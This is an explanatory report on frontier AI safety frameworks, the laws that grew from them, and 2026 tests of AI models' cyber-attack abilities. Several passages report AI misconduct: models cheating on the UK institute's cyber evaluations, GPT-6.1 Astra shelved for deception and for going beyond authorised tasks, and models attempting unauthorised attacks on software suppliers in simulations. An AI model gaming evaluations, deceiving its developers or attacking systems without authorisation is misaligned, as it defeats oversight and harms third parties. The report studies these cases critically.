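METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of a frontier safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

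Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to withhold models whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. Magic, an American start-up, and the South Korean company Naver published theirs in mid-2024. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic, and Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere of Canada and G42 of Abu Dhabi followed within days.

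Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. That is fair for OpenAI but not for Meta. The British government also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the cluster of frameworks published in February 2025 coincided with the Seoul deadline. Anthropic's example shaped the content of the companies' frameworks, but governments probably had more influence on the timing of the later ones.

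Anthropic was also an unlikely source for the practice if the best model or the largest market decides who sets norms. In September 2023, OpenAI had both the strongest public model, GPT-4, and by far the most popular product, ChatGPT. Anthropic led in neither capability nor popularity, but it was close enough to the frontier for rivals to take its policy seriously. METR did not sell models.

By the time of METR's December 2025 edition, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia had published policies too, which brought the total to twelve companies. METR also recorded which elements each policy contained.

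| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
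| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements. Every company included a process for changing its policy, but a third gave no conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy has no capability thresholds and focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. The number of companies with policies therefore overstates how widely the original idea has spread.

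### Chinese frameworks

All twelve adopters had signed the Seoul commitments, but eight other signatories had not published a comparable framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in late 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other six were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

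Chinese organisations have adopted parts of the practice by other means. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments written by a government-backed industry alliance. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its structure resembles that of the American frameworks, with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

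The Shanghai framework is good evidence that ideas from the American frontier reach Chinese researchers. But the laboratory does not make the models most people use, and the developers that signed in Seoul had not followed it with frameworks of their own. Anthropic's count showed that few leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in December that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had disclosed more than in the previous edition.

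### Can companies race to the top?

Anthropic hoped that publishing its policy would start what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have stronger safeguards. The term reverses "race to the bottom", in which companies cut safety work to release products sooner. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the race to the bottom as a collective action problem. All developers would be better off if everyone took precautions, but each expects to gain by taking fewer than the others.

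A small example shows when each kind of race is likely. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. Each adoption lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both companies, and this reduction is worth 2 to each of them. A company that adopts the safeguard also bears its cost, and may win a reward such as customers, recruits or goodwill from regulators. Whatever its rival does, a company gains from adopting if 2 plus the reward exceeds the cost.

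| Cost of the safeguard | Reward for adopting | Gain from adopting, whatever the rival does | Result for each if both adopt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | +1 | Neither adopts |
| 3 | 2 | +1 | +3 | Both adopt |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | +1 | Neither adopts |

A reward of 2 is enough to start a race to the top when the safeguard costs 3. It is not enough when the safeguard costs 5, even though both companies would still benefit if both adopted it. Cheap safeguards should therefore spread as companies follow each other's example, but expensive ones need an agreement or a law.

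The history of the frameworks broadly fits this pattern. Writing a policy takes little effort, and many companies did it. Anthropic reports that it applied level 3, including its classifiers, "at reasonable costs" and that some rivals have since built similar filters against biological weapons. Human trials take more effort, and the Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that none of the other six companies it graded had run one comparable to Anthropic's. Security strong enough to stop the most capable states is harder still. Anthropic cites a study in which the research organisation RAND judged it "currently not possible" and said it would probably need help from government.

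Critics of the race to the top also object that even a successful race raises only the standards of the companies that take part, while a single developer with weak safeguards can release a dangerous model. Anthropic has never argued that its example would be enough by itself. It hoped that voluntary policies would also inform laws.

Companies could instead agree directly to test each other's models or to pause together, but Felstead warns that competition law may deter them. An agreement among rivals to delay products resembles the agreements antitrust authorities exist to prevent. Felstead proposes legislation and official guidance to protect genuine safety cooperation.

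### Companies rewrite their promises

A company can revise a voluntary policy whenever it likes. In April 2025, OpenAI released the second version of its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Fortune (2025) reported that critics also objected to a line that let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The policy therefore permits a race to the bottom, because one careless company could give OpenAI a reason to lower its own standards.

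Anthropic's changes were more gradual at first. In October 2024 it disclosed small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic (2026) lists these policy changes by date.

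The third version, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, drops the policy's basic promise. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause if necessary. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry, which now include protection against theft by hostile states.

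Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument has some force, but it would justify almost any reduction in safeguards by a company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals. It also conflicts with the policy's original purpose of setting an example for rivals to follow.

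Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, on which it grades its own progress. The reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they prove more effective and cost about the same, and in April it clarified that it could still choose to pause.

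Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Their main concern was that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. However, they point out that the pause had always been conditional, because a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported a harsher view among people who follow the company closely, many of whom believed it had broken its word.

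OpenAI's conduct a few months later went against the fear that other companies would weaken their commitments. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its framework. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Shortly before the announcement, two of its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

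OpenAI therefore made a real sacrifice, though the break-in alone might have persuaded it to. It also announced that it would revise the framework again, because the existing one did not cover enough of the risks that arise during training.

### What independent graders find

Several organisations have compared what companies do with what they promised. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger regulation, concluded in December 2025 that more companies were testing for severe risks but that the tests covered few risks and had weak validity. It called the external reviews "far from independent". It considered Meta's framework relatively comprehensive but its trigger for safeguards too high. xAI had published numerical thresholds without specifying what would happen if a model crossed one.

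*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects other grades. The Midas Project, which tracks compliance with the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated every company's risk management weak or very weak, with a top score of 34 percent. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index found that only three of seven companies reported substantial tests for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism.

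These graders work mostly from what companies publish, so a company that does good work without publishing it would score badly. All of them also want companies to do more. Yet they use different methods and still agree that practice lags well behind policy. One would expect this if companies had copied the policy document more readily than the work it describes.

### American states turn the promise into a duty

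California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, went much further than the companies' policies. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after strong opposition from industry.

The bill that succeeded, SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which the leading companies already had. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them and protects the model weights. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not punish employees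 who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains its reasons, so Anthropic could probably have dropped its pause commitment under this law. The law does prohibit a company from publishing one policy and following another, and courts can penalize companies that do so.

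New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act moved towards the same model. The state legislature passed a version in June 2025 that required outside audits and prohibited the release of models with unacceptable risks. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, negotiators had removed the prohibition and made the audits optional. The signed act allows 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger.

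Both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Biden introduced that computing threshold in an October 2023 executive order, and state legislators kept it after President Trump revoked the order. CSIS cites public estimates that only three models exceeded the threshold in May 2026. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they use in training, so the true number is probably higher. The revenue test exempts smaller laboratories, including some with highly capable models.

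Illinois has approved a bill, SB 315, that goes further by requiring outside evaluations, and Michigan and Massachusetts were still considering their own bills in June 2026. The Trump administration opposes state AI laws, and its June 2026 order created only a voluntary system for testing models before release. That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national law with requirements similar to those of the states. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

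According to CSIS, the bills that closely matched company practice became law, while more demanding ones failed or were scaled back. Frontier companies therefore influenced legislation both by supplying a model for lawmakers to copy and by resisting proposals that went beyond it. This left some important gaps. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, for example, no American authority could have required it to do so.

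### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act explains these duties only briefly, so the European Commission asked independent experts to write a detailed code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply, or prove their compliance in another way.

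The code's chapter on safety and security closely resembles a frontier safety framework. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must also obtain outside evaluations unless a similar model is known to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among the code's first signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on that first list. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's four duties for any covered model it offers in Europe.

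The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

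The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions are an early stage of enforcement, but the Seoul commitments gave governments no legal power to demand even this from these companies.

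The office has limited resources for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, includes his remarks and describes delays elsewhere. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

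### Did Brussels set the rules?

The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The usual argument for this is the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for how EU rules spread beyond Europe without a treaty. A foreign company must follow EU rules to serve European customers, and may find it simplest to follow them everywhere. Other governments sometimes then pass similar laws, partly because their exporters already comply and want domestic competitors to do the same.

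Bradford sets five conditions, and frontier AI meets them unevenly:

- **The market must be large.** The EU has about 450 million people and many wealthy business customers, so few developers would give it up entirely.
- **The regulator must be able to enforce its rules.** The AI Office has strong legal powers but a small staff.
- **The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere.** CSIS found that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state. Its computing threshold is ten times lower, and the AI Office can designate smaller models.
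- **Companies must be unable to escape by moving.** The Act follows the customer, so a developer gains nothing by relocating its headquarters.
- **Companies must find it impractical to keep separate versions.** A developer usually trains and tests a model once for the whole world, which favours a single safety process. But it can easily delay or withhold a release in Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could process images.

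OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows the advantage of a single compliance process, since it serves both as the company's framework under California's law and as the public summary that the EU code requires. OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own practices, some of which are stricter. Because the *Frontier Governance Framework* satisfies both governments, it is not evidence of which had more influence.

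CSIS argues that the Brussels effect does not explain why the rules resemble each other. It notes that Biden's executive order came before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models, and that European negotiators used the order's computing threshold as a reference. Many of the same people also worked on several of the rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, supported SB 1047 and later chaired the group that wrote the code's measures for reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report that guided California after the veto. The same few companies commented on every draft. One of the CSIS report's two writers now works for a political group in the European Parliament, so national pride is unlikely to explain why the report gives Europe so little credit.

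The order of events supports this view. The idea of a framework with capability thresholds was nearly two years old when the EU published its code, and the first three companies to adopt such a framework had done so before the AI Act became law. Anthropic cites the code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples of governments requiring what its policy was meant to encourage. The capability claim is right about where the content of these rules came from. Lawmakers looked to frontier companies because they had the only working examples, although the most capable company was not the first to adopt a framework.

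The companies still could not make the practice binding, even on themselves, but the EU could because it controlled access to customers the developers wanted. It did not need a leading model or platform. The EU's influence comes from being a large buyer, whereas the claim that deployment ecosystems decide who sets norms is about suppliers.

European regulators also kept some requirements that companies had dropped or never accepted. Signatories of the code must assess the risk of large-scale manipulation. OpenAI removed manipulation from its critical risks in April 2025 but signed the code about three months later, so it must now assess that risk for its European regulator. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared, though the code may not have been the reason. The third version of Anthropic's policy similarly leaves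 out nuclear and radiological weapons, but California's law includes both, and the company covers its legal obligations in a separate document.

The Act might also reach developers that did not follow the American example. A Chinese company that offers a powerful model to European customers has the same duties as OpenAI, whether or not it has published a framework. CSIS suggests that the AI Office could use its power to designate smaller models to cover one like DeepSeek's, which California's revenue test might miss. The duties would be harder to apply to a model that Europeans had already downloaded, because blocking further sales would not remove the copies.

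## Models with dangerous cyber skills: what a capability lead has bought

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations of its choice, and everyone else had to request it. Other companies had copied Anthropic's safety framework only as far as it suited them, but Anthropic could enforce its own rule on who used Mythos Preview, because at first nobody else could supply the same abilities.

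### What the British tests measured

The best record of how quickly these abilities grew comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, often before companies release them. In its simpler tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

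A real intrusion takes many steps across many machines, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, poorly defended company. It has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, completed 16.

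The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same network, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes the results. In December the institute published results for a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weak defences) | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
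| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

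Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models of similar skill. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent has about a one in four chance of succeeding 3 or fewer times in ten attempts, and about the same chance of succeeding 6 or more times. The gap between 3 and 6 could therefore be luck. Luck is very unlikely to explain the results on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and the two newer models succeeded every time.

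The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and planted no weaknesses in it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027.

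The institute also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too.

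The institute switched off the models' safeguards for all the December tests, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The institute still described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), partly because the models did original security research that it had not seen before. But the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in July the institute found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so the exact success rates deserve some caution. The institute's report of 1 December covers only OpenAI's models, so it shows how far the frontier moved in eight months but not which company was ahead.

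### Who received Mythos Preview, and who asked for it

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had a comparable tool. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the outside launch partners were Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

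On 2 June Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it would admit about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries once each had met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

European officials spent the spring asking for access to Mythos. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have the model, to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). A week later the bank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, told Reuters that European banks needed Mythos to protect themselves, and urged EU authorities to request it from Anthropic or the Trump administration, Becker reported. The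 European Commission had already begun asking for access itself, but in May its spokesperson said it had tried for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. At the end of the month it planned to send officials to San Francisco (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)).

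Nagel accepted that somebody had to prevent misuse. He and the other officials objected to the choice of who got access. In that sense, Anthropic's rule won general acceptance within weeks, and the argument moved on to who should apply it.

The US government also had a say in who got access to Mythos. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, and adds that Anthropic reportedly told the Commission to seek Washington's permission. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reported that American officials had blocked wider distribution on security grounds.

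Britain did better than the EU, at least at first. Its institute was testing Mythos Preview in April, while European authorities had almost no view of the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The institute could offer Anthropic skilled testing, whereas the EU mainly had a law about selling products in Europe, which gives it little power over a company that declines to sell there. But the institute's access did not extend to British businesses. British banks still lacked Mythos in July, according to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, and a government adviser took this as proof that Britain needed its own AI.

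### How long the terms held

A company that controls access to a model can set the terms only until a good substitute appears. A bank that disliked Anthropic's security requirements had to accept them or go without, until another company offered an equivalent on easier terms.

OpenAI had an equivalent model, GPT-5.5, within about a month. The institute found that it had reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and thought such skills were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, a laboratory can catch up with a rival's hacking ability without aiming to. On 11 May, while the EU was still pressing Anthropic, news emerged that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about access to its cyber model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). OpenAI later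 shared a cyber version of GPT-5.5 with the Commission's AI Office, businesses and governments.

No developer can enforce such terms on open-weight models once people have downloaded them. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that the best of these models trailed the closed frontier on cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, suggests that this gap has roughly held. In the institute's tests on three new ranges, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October matched the Mythos model that Anthropic had released in June.

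Anthropic can renew its position by building something stronger, and it has done so several times. In November it offered Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that had passed its vetting (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). Its terms still matter for the newest abilities, but those it set in June now protect very little. Each lead has given defenders perhaps half a year to repair their software. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, so how much the half year helps depends on people who may have thousands of flaws to deal with.

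### Washington takes over the gate

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had automated filters that blocked most hacking-related requests, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

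The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce that demonstration. Anthropic is defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

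On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) noted that the move mirrored Anthropic's own strategy of starting with a select group. The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them.

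At the government's request, but without a formal order, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Restricted release had begun in April as one company's choice, and less than three months later the government was asking that company's main rival to do the same.

The best evidence for the capability claim in any of the AI cases is that a model nobody could match changed the policy of a government that opposed most AI regulation. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* observed that Mythos seemed to make the Trump administration rethink its approach to AI regulation. On 2 June the president signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic says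 it worked closely with officials while they developed this approach.

But the power to enforce the norm passed from the company to the state. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls and warned developers that they might have to find out their users' nationalities. Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web (2026). The order confirmed an old fear in Europe, where some legislators now spoke of a "kill switch" that Washington had actually used.

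The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a common standard for scoring techniques that get round a model's safeguards, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. If regulators adopt the scale, Anthropic and its partners will have written the test for when a government should step in.

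### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

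The concern here was the model's own conduct, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what people might do with it. Vetting customers does little to protect against a model that exceeds its instructions. On the same day, the AI Security Institute published evidence of this problem from simulations in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra attacked other organisations' software suppliers, without authorisation, more often than OpenAI's previous models had. In October the institute examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack of the same general kind.

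OpenAI already had a check for such behaviour, an alignment evaluation it described for GPT-6 Astra that could block a model even from internal use. Shelving GPT-6.1 delayed the company only slightly, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Other laboratories copied restricted release more visibly than they copied OpenAI's cancellation. OpenAI and Anthropic both now have a guarded model for the public and stronger cyber abilities for vetted defenders. OpenAI draws the line differently. It released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public despite rating it "Critical" for cyber skills, which under its framework includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI relies on the model's refusals and on stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks,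 compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same problem at almost the same time, so OpenAI may have reached its arrangement without Anthropic's example.

Other laboratories that followed OpenAI in dropping a finished model over its alignment are harder to find, though one may exist, since a company that quietly cancels a release has no reason to announce it. OpenAI's cancellation still raises a problem for one part of the capability claim. In its forecast of competition in 2028, Anthropic assumes that closely matched laboratories feel too much pressure to hold back, but OpenAI held back when Anthropic was close behind or slightly ahead.

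### The Pentagon refuses Anthropic's conditions

Customers can also reject a laboratory's terms, as the American military did when Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems. By the time the government lifted the export controls in June, the administration and the company had been in what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "bitter four-month standoff".

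The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

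The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ability also lets a developer of a closed model enforce conditions on its customers. A military that depends on a model has an understandable reason to worry about a supplier who could change it, but the ruling means that a laboratory's control over its model can count against it in a dispute with its own government.

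Anthropic could impose its terms for Mythos on European banks and the European Commission, which could only make requests, but not on the US government, which could restrict Anthropic's exports and label it a risk. A capability lead can let a company set norms for foreigners, but the company can set them for its own government only if that government agrees.

### Proposals to slow down

Some of the companies' staff have asked the government to use its power more. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the United States to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

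Dario Amodei called for stricter controls on AI as the year went on. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research that speeds up the other three dangers. The government could block the release of a model that failed. In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the government's proposed power from releases to training. It also proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

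David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis, because large laboratories can afford testing and delays that a small competitor could not. Amodei's rivals may support the plan because they are alarmed, or because its rules suit established companies. But the plan would bind Anthropic first, and capture does not explain why more than a thousand employees signed a letter asking for something similar.

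A more practical difficulty is that a country can wait only as long as its lead allows. The institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, which is roughly the American lead, since the best of them are Chinese. Waiting two to three months would use up about 30 to 75 percent of that lead. If Chinese developers never waited, American laboratories that started five months ahead and waited three months with each generation of models would be two months ahead after the first generation and one month behind after the second. This calculation overstates the loss, because laboratories could do other work while they waited, and it covers only cyber skills. But it explains why proposals to pace AI development quickly raise the question of an agreement with Beijing.

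### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Anthropic expected a capability lead to give Washington more leverage in safety talks with China. The two countries discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After the September meeting, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

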